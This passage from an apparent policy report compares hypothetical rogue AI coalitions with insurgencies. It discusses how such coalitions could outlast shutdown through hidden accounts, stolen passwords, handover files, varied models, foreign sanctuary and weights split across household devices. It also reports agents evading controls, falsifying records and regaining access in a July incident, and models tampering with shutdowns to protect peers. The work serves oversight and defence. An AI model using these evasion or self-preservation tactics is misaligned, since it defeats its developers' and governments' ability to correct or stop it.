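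Some AI leaders would still be hard to replace. One might hold the only password to a server, or have a much larger computing budget than the others, as the July successor did. To disable a coalition, a developer would do better to look for things only one instance has, such as passwords, secret keys and unshared notes, than to look for the instance that gives the most orders.

### A hundred members with one flaw

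Copies are easy to replace, but they tend to share weaknesses. Suppose a coalition has 100 instances, each with a 10 percent chance of being lost every month, and no replacements. Each instance has a 0.9^12, or about 28 percent, chance of lasting a year, so on average 28 will remain.

If the losses are independent, some members will almost certainly survive. The chance of losing all 100 is about 0.72^100, or a few in a thousand trillion. But if every member has the same flaw, such as a habit that gives it away, the developer could discover it and stop them all. If the chance of this is 10 percent each month, the average number of survivors is still 28, but there is a 28 percent chance that all 100 survive and a 72 percent chance that none do. Adding more copies would not help, because they would have the flaw too.

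A coalition could protect itself by running its members on different models. With 20 members on each of five models, and a separate flaw in each model, the chance of losing everyone within a year falls to 19 percent, and with ten models it is under 4 percent. But the members would lose some of the advantages of being copies, such as understanding each other's very short messages.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reaches a similar result in a model of natural selection among AI systems. A "lineage" in the model is a group of instances that share a policy, such as those of one model family. In each training and deployment cycle, an instance either uses some of its resources to do something useful for humans or uses them all to copy itself. Occasionally a shock, such as a coordinated shutdown or a failure of shared weights, hits the whole lineage at once.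 The instances then need somebody to restore them, and humans may prefer to restore the useful ones.

In one of their examples, a shock comes in one cycle out of twenty, and humans restore only the useful instances. In a normal cycle, each selfish instance becomes 2 instances on average and each useful one becomes 1.8. In a shock, the selfish instances are lost and the useful ones keep their number. A lineage of only selfish instances grows fastest until the first shock, which wipes it out. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run is half useful and half selfish. It multiplies by 1.9 in a normal cycle and loses half its members in a shock.

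This mixture works only if the instances choose separately. Let f be the chance that an instance chooses to be useful. The lineage's long-run growth rate is then

separate choices: average of log(f × useful growth + (1 − f) × selfish growth)

same choice: f × average of log(useful growth) + (1 − f) × average of log(selfish growth)

The averages are over normal cycles and shocks. In the first formula, the useful members' growth can make up for the selfish members' losses in the same cycle. In the second, all the instances are useful or all are selfish, so nothing can make up for a bad choice. If the whole lineage in this example chose its behaviour by one coin toss each cycle, it would have a 2.5 percent chance of extinction per cycle and only about an 8 percent chance of lasting 100 cycles. Lo and Zhao prove that a lineage whose instances all act together gains nothing from mixing the two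 kinds of behaviour, so selection generally pushes it entirely toward one or the other.

Their paper is theoretical and is about whether evolution favours AI that helps people, not whether AI agents can conspire. But its point about acting together also applies to a coalition. Copies that all decide alike may escape the collective action problem, but they would all join, so none would be left if the developer caught and stopped those that did. If members chose separately, the coalition would have more trouble recruiting, but some copies that had never taken part would be left. Withdrawing the whole model, as OpenAI did in July, would remove those copies too.

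### What an AI organization can leave behind

A human organization continues because some of its members stay. AI agents may run for only hours or days, so an organization of them that lasted for months would have to replace all its members many times. Several things that outlast any single agent could keep the organization going.

| What remains | What it can pass on | How a developer could remove it |
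|---|---|---|
| Notes and handover files | Methods, plans, a written purpose | Delete the files |
| Hidden accounts and stolen passwords | Access to machines | Close the accounts and change the passwords |
| The model's weights | Skills and habits, but no record of events | Retrain or withdraw the model |
| Text from earlier runs used in training | Habits, passed on to a later model | Filter the training data |

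Filtering may be difficult because a model can pick up another model's traits from data that seem unrelated to them, as Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They gave one model a preference for owls, had it produce lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model also came to prefer owls. This worked when both models had started from the same base model, but generally not when they had started from different ones. A preference for owls is far simpler than a plan to deceive a developer, but a trait could still survive from one version of a model to the next without anybody seeing it in the data.

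An organization is less likely to survive if a quite different model replaces the old one. The new model can read the old notes, but it may not share the goals of the models that wrote them. It might carry on the work, ignore the notes or show them to a human, much as Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in Vaid's experiments. A developer that suspected a hidden organization could therefore give the organization's files to a model with a record of reporting problems.

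### Persisting and starting again

An organization can resemble an earlier one without being a continuation of it. An organization persists if later members use what earlier members left, such as their files, access or agreements. It re-forms if similar models in a similar situation build it again without inheriting any of these. The Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda did some of both, since it arose in the same region as the Holy Spirit Movement and took in some of that movement's defeated fighters.

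July seems to provide one case of re-formation and one of persistence. Agents built a new board after OpenAI erased the earlier one, which was a re-formation, though training may have carried over the habit of looking for a board. The agents of 19 July, which used their predecessors' files, are the better case of persistence. They inherited a means of access, but there is no evidence that they also inherited a purpose.

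A developer could run two tests to learn whether an organization returns because the same model is in the same situation or because its files survived. The first would put the same model in the same situation with every file erased. If the organization returned, the model and its situation would be enough to produce it. The second would put a different model in that situation with the old files intact. If that model took up the old plans, but did not do so without the files, the files would be sustaining the organization.

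What the developer should do depends on whether a single organization persists or new ones keep forming. If a single organization persists, the developer can end it by deleting its files and closing its accounts. If new ones keep forming, the developer has to change the model or the situation, for instance by removing impossible tasks from its tests. Re-formation may be worse for the developer, because catching every current member would not prevent the next organization. It also has a serious drawback for the agents, because each new organization has to rediscover the old one's methods and regain access. The new organization may also end up with different goals.

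### Whether agents keep a goal

For an AI organization to last, its members must also keep pursuing the same goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents do so in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by giving them a goal and then pressuring them to pursue a competing one. The best agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its original goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. But all the models drifted somewhat, and they became more likely to continue patterns in their own recent actions.

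Newer models can work for much longer, but a little drift could still add up. If an agent has a 1 percent chance of losing its goal in every 100,000 tokens, it has about a 40 percent chance of losing it within five million, and some of the July transcripts ran to millions of tokens. An agent could reduce this risk by rereading a written statement of its purpose, as long as nobody had changed the statement. But the members' commitment to a rebellion could weaken if keeping it meant giving something up, as the commitment of Chassang's farming agents to humans did.

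An agent can also stop working toward its goal without adopting another. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had agents run a simulated vending machine business over very long periods. Even the best models failed badly in some runs, often after misreading when a delivery would arrive. One agent decided that the business had closed and, when it was still charged the $2 daily fee, tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime.

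In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele and colleagues divided models' errors into a consistent part, like arrows that all land to the left of the target, and a random part, like arrows scattered around it. They called the random share "incoherence", so an agent with a total error of 10, of which 7 is random, has an incoherence of 70 percent. The longer models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Greater ability did not reliably reduce incoherence, and in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones.

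This is fairly reassuring about long conspiracies, because agents that fail at random will not keep working toward the same forbidden goal. But the researchers measured errors on assigned tasks, and a group can correct some of its members' random mistakes by comparing their results, though it is much less likely to correct a mistake they all share. For days, hundreds of the July agents held the same false belief that an automated check existed.

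More recent systems have sustained much larger projects, such as the proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem, but a computer could check every step of that work. A hidden coalition would need its own way to check that it still had the same purpose after months of turnover among its members.

### Models that protect other models

Agents might also stay together if they wanted to keep each other running. Potter, Crispino and colleagues tested this in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026). They gave a model a routine job, such as evaluating another AI system, and let it discover from files that the other system faced shutdown. Models from several companies sometimes protected the other system without being told to, by inflating its score, tampering with the shutdown mechanism or copying its weights to another server. How often this happened varied widely between models and situations.

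If such behaviour is common, it could help an organization survive in a way that notes and shared weights cannot. A model that the developer trusted to carry out a shutdown might quietly leave some members running, even if it had not joined the coalition and did not know that one existed.

The experiment does not show why the models did this. They may have copied the loyalty of characters in stories, or judged that the shutdown was unfair, and either motive could disappear in a different setting. In other settings, Anthropic's rival copies repeatedly killed each other's work, and July's recruiters urged other agents to give up their remaining budgets. A model that protects an unfamiliar model in one test may sacrifice a copy of itself in another if the copy is in its way.

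## Sanctuary, outside support and the response of governments

A rebel group that has lost its leaders and most of its fighters can still recover if it has somewhere safe to go. Salehyan's 2006 dissertation, *Rebels Without Borders*, argues that foreign refuges explain much of how rebellions survive, because rebels can cross borders where a state's police and army usually have to stop. Salehyan found that 55 percent of rebel groups had used territory outside the country they were fighting.

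On 24 December 1989, Charles Taylor entered Liberia from Côte d'Ivoire with a few dozen men carrying rifles and pistols. President Samuel Doe had thousands of troops, but Taylor's men could avoid them by slipping back over the border. They held out until people who resented Doe's favouritism toward his own ethnic group joined them, and within a year Doe was dead. The border had protected Taylor's group through the early months, when most of Lewis's Ugandan groups failed.

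Rebels find shelter in neighbouring states that are either rivals of the rebels' government or too weak to keep them out. Refuges abroad also make peace talks more likely to fail, because a government cannot easily check how strong a group is in another country or whether it has disbanded there.

### How 89 insurgencies ended

*How Insurgencies End*, a 2010 RAND study by Ben Connable and Martin Libicki, examined 89 insurgencies for patterns in how they end. Researchers judged who had won each one and what outside help the rebels had received. They called a sanctuary voluntary if the host state accepted the rebels and involuntary if it lacked the means to stop them. Rebels had won 26 of the insurgencies and governments had won 28. The other 35 had ended in a mixed result or were still going on.

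| Rebels' outside help | Rebels won | Government won |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary sanctuary | 20 | 12 |
| Involuntary sanctuary | 3 | 3 |
| No sanctuary | 3 | 13 |
| State sponsor that stayed | 19 | 3 |
| State sponsor that withdrew | 2 | 8 |
| Help from non-state groups only | 4 | 5 |
| No outside support | 1 | 12 |

Rebels with a willing host won almost two-thirds of the decided cases, while those with no sanctuary won fewer than a fifth. Connable and Libicki suspect that a willing host matters largely because it also gives other help, though the six decided cases of involuntary sanctuary are too few to prove much. The difference in win rates is even larger between rebels whose sponsors stayed and those whose sponsors withdrew.

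Losing outside support helped bring a quick end to the communist insurgency in Greece. The rebels had camps, weapons and training from Yugoslavia until July 1949, when its leader, Tito, closed the border because they had sided with the Soviet Union against him. The war was over by the end of the year. The Greek army had also nearly doubled in size and was fighting much better by then, and the rebels had made themselves easier targets by trying to hold ground like a regular army.

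The figures therefore show only a correlation, and some sponsors probably leave because their rebels are already losing. The study's results for governments show how such comparisons can mislead. Governments supported by foreign troops or aircraft won 4 of 9 decided cases, while those with no significant foreign help won 22 of 39. Foreign troops may well help, but the governments most likely to ask for them are those in serious trouble, which may explain the lower win rate.

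About half of the insurgencies lasted more than ten years. One that passed its turning point at around ten years typically took until its sixteenth year to die out. The violence usually declined slowly when governments won and stopped more abruptly when rebels did. Of the decided cases that lasted beyond ten years, governments eventually won 17 and lost 13, so survival alone did not bring the rebels victory. These figures describe groups that had survived their early stage, so they do not contradict the high failure rate in Uganda.

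Some defeated groups split into smaller, more violent ones, or went quiet and came back later, as the Shining Path did. RAND notes that an insurgency can be effectively over for several years before either side realizes it.

### What sponsors want

A state that sponsors rebels can hurt a rival without going to war. Salehyan's *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations* argues that the state gives up some control over its foreign policy in return, because the rebels have their own aims. The rebels, in turn, depend on a government that may lose interest. Jonas Savimbi's UNITA movement in Angola had help from at least a dozen governments, but none fully committed, and the movement ended in defeat after Savimbi died in an ambush in 2002.

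Civilians may suffer from sponsorship too. Salehyan, Siroky and Wood (2014), in *External Rebel Sponsorship and Civilian Abuse*, argue that rebels with foreign money need fewer resources from the people around them and so have less reason to win them over. This resembles Weinstein's argument about rebels who live off minerals or drugs, except that a sponsor can object to how its money is used. A doctoral thesis by Mehrl distinguishes "hard" and "soft" delegation, which give sponsors different degrees of control, and finds that only soft delegation increased rebels' violence against civilians.

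### Where an AI coalition could take refuge

No government is known to have sheltered a rogue AI system, so the argument here is based on the experience of rebels. An AI coalition needs a place where the people who want to stop it cannot switch it off, and at least four kinds of place might meet this need.

A coalition of misaligned AI systems could run on computers in a country that refuses to cooperate. This sanctuary is voluntary if the host government knowingly protects the coalition, and involuntary if the government cannot police its own data centres. In the involuntary case, the coalition still has to pay its bills and avoid provoking anyone who could shut it down.

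Someone could keep a private copy of a misaligned model's weights on an offline disk. The disk would be very hard to find and cost almost nothing to keep, but someone would have to decide to run the model.

Neglected machines, such as the infected TV boxes that worry Anthropic's researchers, need no human's consent but can run only small models.

The developer's own computers could also be a refuge if the developer does not know what is happening or will not act. Rebels have also found sanctuary inside the country they were fighting. During 2004, American forces stayed out of the Iraqi city of Fallujah for months while negotiations went on, and al-Qaida in Iraq used the time to become the country's dominant insurgent group. Connable and Libicki think that losing refuges inside Iraq later did more to defeat the group in Anbar province than anything on the Syrian border. OpenAI's shared software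 service was such a refuge, since staff had traced suspicious activity to it in June and let the test continue. Another developer might understand the danger and still delay because the model is valuable or a competitor is close behind.

A stored copy always depends on a human sponsor, as does a coalition that a host government or developer knowingly protects. The sponsor's aims matter even more in these cases than they do for rebels. Côte d'Ivoire could not copy Charles Taylor, the Liberian rebel leader it backed, but a government that holds a model's weights can start as many copies as its hardware can run, retrain them to obey, and delete any that pursue their own plans. It therefore has little reason to treat the coalition as a partner. The copies that survive may be a tool of that government rather than a coalition pursuing its own ends.

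Sponsors who want to preserve the AI unchanged are likely to be poorer. The Reddit users Lopez describes saved files so they could revive a persona, but few individuals can afford to run a leading model at scale. The sponsors with the most compute therefore have the strongest reasons to change the AI they shelter, unless they cannot tell that its aims differ from theirs.

Sponsorship could also make a coalition more dangerous to everyone else. An agent that gets its computing power from a foreign government does not need to earn money or keep users satisfied. The reasoning of Salehyan and colleagues implies that its conduct would depend mainly on what the sponsor would tolerate.

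### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an exercise that RAND researchers ran with four groups over two months, beginning in the spring of 2025. In two-hour sessions, the groups played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. In the first turn, a cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories, and their motives were unknown.

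In the first turn, the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They could not prepare to confront China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess in the first week could have ruined their chance of responding correctly in the second.

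They did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. In the second turn every group wanted to strike back at the AI, but none knew how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area.

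The players lacked a quick way to analyse an AI model or trace its origin, a list of which systems to unplug first, and a reliable way to shut down some systems without shutting down all of them. Private companies owned most of the systems they wanted to switch off. The players also wanted backups for services such as finance, food and health care, a private channel to Beijing, and a plan written in advance. Members of one group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephones they would use to coordinate. Two groups could not agree on whether to encourage citizens to destroy suspect machines.

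An exercise like this is a good way to find gaps in plans. People who have held senior posts know what they would ask for in a crisis, and if all four groups ask for something that does not exist, officials have good reason to consider building it. The exercise can also expose conflicts between plans, such as the one over China.

The exercise cannot show how likely such an attack is or whether the players' choices would have worked. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, mainly because the scenario began with the agents already spread around the world. It skipped the period when a rebel organization is weakest, and the agents never had to find computers, pay for them or maintain discipline among themselves. The players were also an imperfect stand-in for a cabinet. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, and one group of 12 had only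 one current or former official.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes similar sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In that scenario, criminals were misusing a government-backed model, so there were human suspects to arrest.

### Warning signs

The players' first warning was 26 deaths. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose a way to notice trouble sooner, adapted from the methods intelligence agencies use to anticipate attacks. Their report for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, lists seven behaviours to watch for:

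- scheming, or secretly pursuing other goals while seeming to cooperate
- manipulating people, or coordinating with other AI systems to get around human control
- deception
- resisting shutdown or replacement
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing a goal that fitted the training but causes harm in new situations
- drifting gradually away from intended behaviour

The warning scale runs from level 0, where nobody has observed any of these behaviours, to level 5, where corrections no longer work and the harm is widespread. At level 1, the behaviours appear only in research and controlled tests. Level 4 involves widespread incidents in real use, three or more of the behaviours in a single case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm.

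The July incident, five months later, does not fit neatly on this scale, which works best when tests stay separate from the outside world. The incident began in a controlled test, as at level 1, but the agents coordinated around human controls, took over machines without permission, falsified some records and broke into a real company. Much of this behavior belongs at level 4.

All seven signs also describe how AI systems behave, not whether a group of them could last. To judge that, it would help to know whether agents replace lost coordinators, reuse their predecessors' files or rebuild a channel after the developer deletes it, all of which the July agents did.

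Governments fighting rebels also watch for signs of decline, such as desertions and tips from residents, but these can mislead. According to RAND, the number of defectors to the South Vietnamese side rose from about 18,000 to more than 40,000 in the year after the Vietcong's Tet Offensive of 1968. The Vietcong were in trouble, but American support for the war was collapsing at the same time, and the South lost. A fall in suspicious messages between AI agents would be at least as hard to interpret, since it could mean that the agents had stopped or that they had moved to a channel that was harder to monitor.

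### Containment, eradication and recovery

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes three steps that might follow once an AI system is beyond anyone's control. The first is containment, which cuts the system off from the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power it needs, so that it can't spread or do more harm. Eradication, which the paper calls threat neutralization, removes whatever is left. Recovery restores the services that the AI or the response has damaged.

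He sorts containment into three classes by how much harm it would do. The mildest affects no more than a single data centre. The next shuts down whole groups of data centres or parts of the network, which could break supply chains within days. The most drastic would cut power and production, and would probably harm billions of people by interrupting medical care, food and water. He argues that officials should choose this only if the AI threatens something even worse.

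The right method also depends on whether the AI systems are resisting. When systems have only triggered each other, as trading programs do in a stock market crash, an automatic circuit breaker can stop them and then reset. Against a system that is trying to escape control, officials would escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they had confirmed that it was safe to relax it. The July agents fall between these two cases, because they had no plan to escape human control but some of them regained access they had lost.

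Officials must eradicate the AI before they turn everything back on, or they will face the same emergency again. Gruetzemacher describes how an AI might prepare for eradication efforts by dividing its weights among many household devices and leaving behind a small program that reads the news. When the news suggested that the emergency was over, the program would reassemble the weights and restart the model. He also considers a proposal by Michael Vermeer, one of the designers of the RAND exercise, for an AI built to hunt down rogue ones. A serious drawback is that it would probably need as much freedom as its target.

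The framework draws careful distinctions, but nobody has tested them in practice, and it leaves out how officials would detect an incident or verify that it was over. Gruetzemacher admits this, but his plan depends on verification, because each day of searching adds to the damage from the shutdown. He therefore wants governments to prepare food supplies and backup power beforehand, which would reduce the harm and make leaders more willing to act.

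### How a government would know it had won

A government has some much stronger options against an AI coalition than against rebels. It can order companies to cancel accounts, block payments and cut off electricity, all without sending soldiers. Greece needed an army of nearly 200,000 to defeat its rebels, while OpenAI took a little over a week to stop the July agents on its own machines. The advantage is smaller when someone else owns the machines, and it largely disappears when they are in a hostile country.

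When rebels surrender, they hand in weapons, accept amnesties and go home, and their neighbours can see that they have. The removal of an AI system is harder to confirm, because deleting one copy of a model does not show that no others remain. Even OpenAI, searching its own systems, at first missed a saved version of the July model.

Suppose a thousand copies are hidden, and a search has a 99 percent chance of finding each one. The chance of finding them all is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 percent. A second, independent search would raise that chance to about 90 percent. But searches are rarely independent, because both will miss copies in a country that refuses to admit investigators.

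Officials would not know how many copies to look for, so they would have to judge what it means to find none. If they start out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that some copy survived, then after an unsuccessful search

chance of a survivor = (0.2 × chance of missing it) / (0.2 × chance of missing it + 0.8)

If the search would miss a surviving copy half the time, finding nothing lowers the chance that one survives only to 11 percent. If it would miss one time in ten, the chance falls to about 2.4 percent. Suppose that keeping the networks off costs $10 billion a day and a second outbreak would cost $1 trillion. Another day of searching is then worth its cost only if it cuts the chance of an outbreak by at least one percentage point, and at 2.4 percent little is left to cut. With numbers like these, officials would soon switch the networks back on while still unsure whether a copy had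 survived.

Governments may be able to tolerate some surviving copies, because a copy that had lost its organization would be about as weak as a new rebel group and would face an enemy that now knew what to look for. However, as Gruetzemacher warns, the copy might also have learned from its defeat. Even so, governments have often had to live with the remnants of a defeated insurgency, and they could never destroy every copy of a model whose weights anyone can download. It may be more realistic to monitor the large computers that a surviving copy would need in order to grow.

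## Human factions that use AI in place of members

A human faction that uses AI can buy computers, whereas a surviving copy of a model would have to find its own. The faction also has bank accounts, legal names and a purpose that outlasts any one task, but it usually lacks people. Rebels, terrorists and coup plotters need others to plan, translate, keep accounts, watch the police and fight, and anyone they approach may refuse or inform on them. If AI did enough of this work, a few people might be able to do what once took hundreds.

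### Fewer people to persuade

The gain depends on how much of the group's work AI can take over:

members needed = members needed before × (1 − share of the work AI does)

If each member has a 2 percent chance of informing in any year, independently of the others, a group of 100 has about a 13 percent chance (0.98^100) of getting through the year without an informer. A hacking gang of that size that hands 85 percent of its work to AI needs only 15 people, which raises its chance to 74 percent. A rebel army of the same size that hands over 10 percent, mostly office work, still needs 90 people, so its chance rises only to 16 percent. The 85 and 10 percent shares are invented, but recent cases give some idea of which kinds of work AI can do.

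### What AI has done for armed groups so far

Hacking is the work in which AI has come closest to replacing a group's members. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organizations. The company estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and the model sometimes reported passwords that did not work. Earlier that year, one criminal had used the same tool to extort at least 17 organizations. Although these attackers were spies and thieves, an armed rebel group could use such tools too. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents were attacking a company that no person had chosen as a target.

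AI has also helped with planning, though not by much. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites several attacks and plots in 2025 whose planners used AI, including the bombing of a clinic in Palm Springs and the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas. The paper reports little evidence that AI made these attacks more effective than older methods would have been. The Las Vegas bomber acted alone, so AI did not take the place of any member. However, AI can answer questions, which a manual cannot, and can replace a human adviser who might go to the police.

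Propaganda is easier to automate, and a group can now do without many of its translators and video editors. In 2024, Islamic State supporters released videos with AI-generated newsreaders. Europol, the European Union's police agency, found generative AI in terrorist propaganda and hate speech that year, but attackers still relied on arson, bombs, knives and guns. David Wells, a researcher cited by Kempkey and colleagues, reviewed the public cases in 2025 and found none in which generative AI gave terrorists an ability they would have struggled to get without it.

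There is no well-documented case of an armed group handing its bookkeeping to AI, though AI is suited to the work. The 2025 extortionist had the model study victims' financial records to decide how much to demand. A group like al-Qaida in Iraq could use AI to replace some of the clerks who checked its expense reports, but it would still face Shapiro's trade-off between control and secrecy, because soldiers can capture records on a laptop as easily as records on paper.

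AI has probably changed surveillance more for governments than for rebels. It can search camera footage and phone records far faster than people can, but states and large companies own most of the cameras and networks. Rebels still have to ask villagers which of their neighbours have been talking to the police.

Drones have spread quickly in fighting, but people still build and fly most of them. Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Cartel members reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign volunteer legion to learn to fly drones, but attacks were already increasing before those reports. Ukraine also reportedly sent about 150 drones and 20 experienced operators to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Syrian rebel group that led the overthrow of the government in December 2024. That help played only a modest role in the overthrow, and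 the group had been making drones since 2019.

In these cases, Kempkey and colleagues saw human skills spread from one war to another, but did not see AI spread. By 2025, some Ukrainian army units had software that replaced some pilots by letting one operator choose a target while several drones coordinated the strike among themselves. If this software reaches rebels the same way flying skills did, fighting could become more like hacking, but rebels would still need people to build, transport and launch the drones.

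### What mobile phones did for rebels and informers

Mobile phones also seemed likely to let rebels do more with fewer people, and their effects are easier to measure than AI's because phones have been around longer. A commander with a phone can check on distant fighters without sending a courier and coordinate attacks by units that never meet. Charles Taylor reportedly used phones to control his commanders in Liberia.

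In *Technology and Collective Action* (2013), Pierskalla and Hollenbach expected mobile phones to increase violence by making it easier for rebels to organize. They divided Africa into 10,674 squares, each about 55 kilometres across, and compared phone coverage in 2007 with records of deadly violence in 2008. Phones worked in 37 percent of the squares, and violence occurred in 3.3 percent. They accounted for population, income, earlier conflict and distance from the capital. Because violence might also affect where companies build, they ran a second analysis using differences in how phone markets were regulated and how competitive they were, both of which influence coverage. In a third analysis, they followed the same squares over three years.

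All three approaches linked coverage to more violence. *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (Shapiro and Weidmann, 2015) reports an increase of 0.5 to 1 percentage point in the following year, which is 15 to 30 percent above the base of 3.3 percent.

In Iraq, however, Shapiro and Weidmann found that for most of the war, insurgent attacks decreased in districts where mobile phone coverage improved. They combined military records of attacks from 2004 to 2009 with data on when Zain, the country's largest phone company, switched on its towers. Bomb attacks fell sharply around towers that brought phone service to a new area, but not around towers that only added capacity where phones already worked. The drop was about 40 percent of the average level of violence, and each tower cost between $50,000 and $200,000.

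The insurgents had wanted the phones, which they used to set off bombs and coordinate attacks. They attacked water and electricity supplies but spared the phone network, and some even threatened phone companies for building too slowly. But phones also let residents send tips from home, without being seen meeting a soldier, and let American forces track insurgents and listen to their calls. Phone tracking helped American forces find and kill the leader of al-Qaida in Iraq in 2006. Shapiro and Weidmann could not measure how much tips and tracking each contributed, because the records are secret. The Taliban in Afghanistan were more wary of phones and ordered companies to switch off towers at night so that villagers could not call in tips.

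Differences in how violence is reported may explain part of the gap between the two studies. Journalists are more likely to hear about a killing in a place with phones, which would make phones look more dangerous in the African data. Pierskalla and Hollenbach reply that the link between phones and violence was weaker far from capitals, where they would expect reporting problems to make it stronger. Shapiro and Weidmann doubt that reporting explains the whole result, but think the true effect is probably much smaller.

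Governments also differ in what they can do with information. American and Iraqi forces could act on a tip within hours, while many African governments had few means of using one. Shapiro and Siegel, in *Will cell phones help insurgents?*, conclude that a technology's effect on a conflict depends heavily on local conditions, and warn against basing policy on averages across very different places.

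The Iraqi case is a reason not to treat a group's enthusiasm for AI as evidence that AI helps it. But phones gave every villager a safer way to inform, whereas AI mainly reduces the number of members who know enough to inform. A group that uses AI may still have to let a company see its plans.

### Suppliers who can watch and cut access

A company that runs an AI model can read what users ask the model to do, which reveals more than a phone company's records of who called whom. Anthropic detected the hacking campaign on its own service in September 2025, banned the accounts and notified victims. A faction that depends on such a company could lose most of its workforce within hours if the company bans its accounts. Rebels who depend on a foreign sponsor face a similar risk, because the sponsor can withdraw its support, although the AI company never intended to support the faction.

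For the gang of 15 hackers, the AI supplier is one more possible informer. If the supplier has a 30 percent chance of catching them each year, their chance of getting through the year falls from 74 to 52 percent. If its chance is above about 82 percent, they are more likely to be caught than the 100 people who used no AI. OpenAI's failure to monitor its own tests in July suggests that we shouldn't assume suppliers catch most misuse.

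Open-weight models remove this danger because a group can run one on its own computer, where nobody can monitor its use or take the model back. The group can also retrain it to stop refusing requests. But the best open models are usually less capable than the best closed ones, so the group may need more people. If an open model does 70 percent of the hackers' work instead of 85 percent, they need 30 members and have a 55 percent chance of avoiding an informer for a year. That is slightly better than their chance of avoiding both an informer and detection by the supplier if they use the stronger model and the supplier catches them 30 percent of the time.

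An established group can afford the hardware. Renting one H100 chip for a day would cost less than 1 percent of what al-Qaida in Iraq took in each day in Anbar province, and buying one would cost about two days' income. A human faction can also get a chip more easily than an AI coalition can, because it has people to order the chip, receive it and plug it in.

Cutting off access to AI models works best against groups that need the newest ones. It is less effective against groups whose work an older model can do well enough, and each new open release expands the range of such work.

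### More attacks, or more successful ones?

Kempkey and colleagues examine how AI and smaller wars together might affect catastrophic terrorism. They use a standard formula:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is how often groups attempt attacks, the success rate is the share of attempts that work, and severity is the damage a successful attack does. The paper then estimates how likely each factor is to increase as AI improves. Its terms come from a scale that British intelligence analysts use, in which "unlikely" means 25 to 35 percent, "realistic possibility" 40 to 50 percent, "likely" 55 to 75 percent and "highly likely" 80 to 90 percent.

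| Source of change | Higher attempt rate | Higher success rate | Greater severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and technology from war zones | Unlikely | Highly likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI help with planning | Likely | Likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI help with coordination between groups | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Low |

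Skills learned in a war make an attack more likely to succeed but do not give anyone a new reason to attempt one. Help with planning could let more people try, but they must still get materials, build a weapon and use it before the police find them. Bomb-making manuals have been freely available for decades without causing a surge in sophisticated attacks. Kempkey and colleagues expect these practical barriers to weaken if AI agents learn to buy materials and operate equipment as well as give advice.

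Coordination is the most speculative of these changes. Iran spent four decades building its network of allied armed groups. AI might shorten that process by handling routine messages and supplies, but the groups would still have to trust one another. The paper cites a study of Indonesian terrorist networks, which found that trust in the leaders who ran operations mattered more than ideology. For the near term, the paper rates AI-enabled coordination as unlikely to increase any of the three factors, and it rates every source in the table as unlikely to increase severity.

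Overall, they think more of these smaller wars would probably increase the expected harm. The ratings show only the direction of change, so the same table would fit a 1 percent rise in all three factors, which would raise expected harm by about 3 percent, and a doubling of all three, which would raise it eightfold. In making the ratings, they also assume that armed groups will get access to sufficiently capable AI, but they do not predict when.

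### What a small group gives up

Besides carrying out tasks, members bring a rebel group local knowledge and relationships. They know which paths the soldiers use and whose cousin works for the police. Their families feed and hide them, and villagers may accept a court only if people they know run it. The Congolese rebels who ran a census and a monthly tax could have left the records to software, but they would still have needed people in the villages to collect the money and enforce the rules.

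This objection is persuasive for groups that want to govern territory. A faction of 15 people with excellent AI could not hold a town, and its members would have few relatives nearby to warn them that the army was coming.

A faction does not need territory to carry out extortion, sabotage, theft of secrets, assassination or an attack meant to kill as many people as possible. Kempkey and colleagues note that groups with close ties to local people tend to avoid indiscriminate mass killing because they would lose recruits, money and legitimacy. A faction that gets its labour from AI depends less on local people, so it would lose less by such killing. Weinstein's theory makes a similar prediction about rebels with easy access to money. Replacing members with AI could therefore make a group less able to rule and less restrained in its violence.

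Such a faction might not last, though. If the police arrest five of its 15 people, it loses a third of its members, and perhaps the only ones who know the passwords. Good records and a capable model would help it train replacements, but it would still have to recruit them. If the police arrest everyone, an AI that only follows orders has no reason to carry on.

### Taking power from inside

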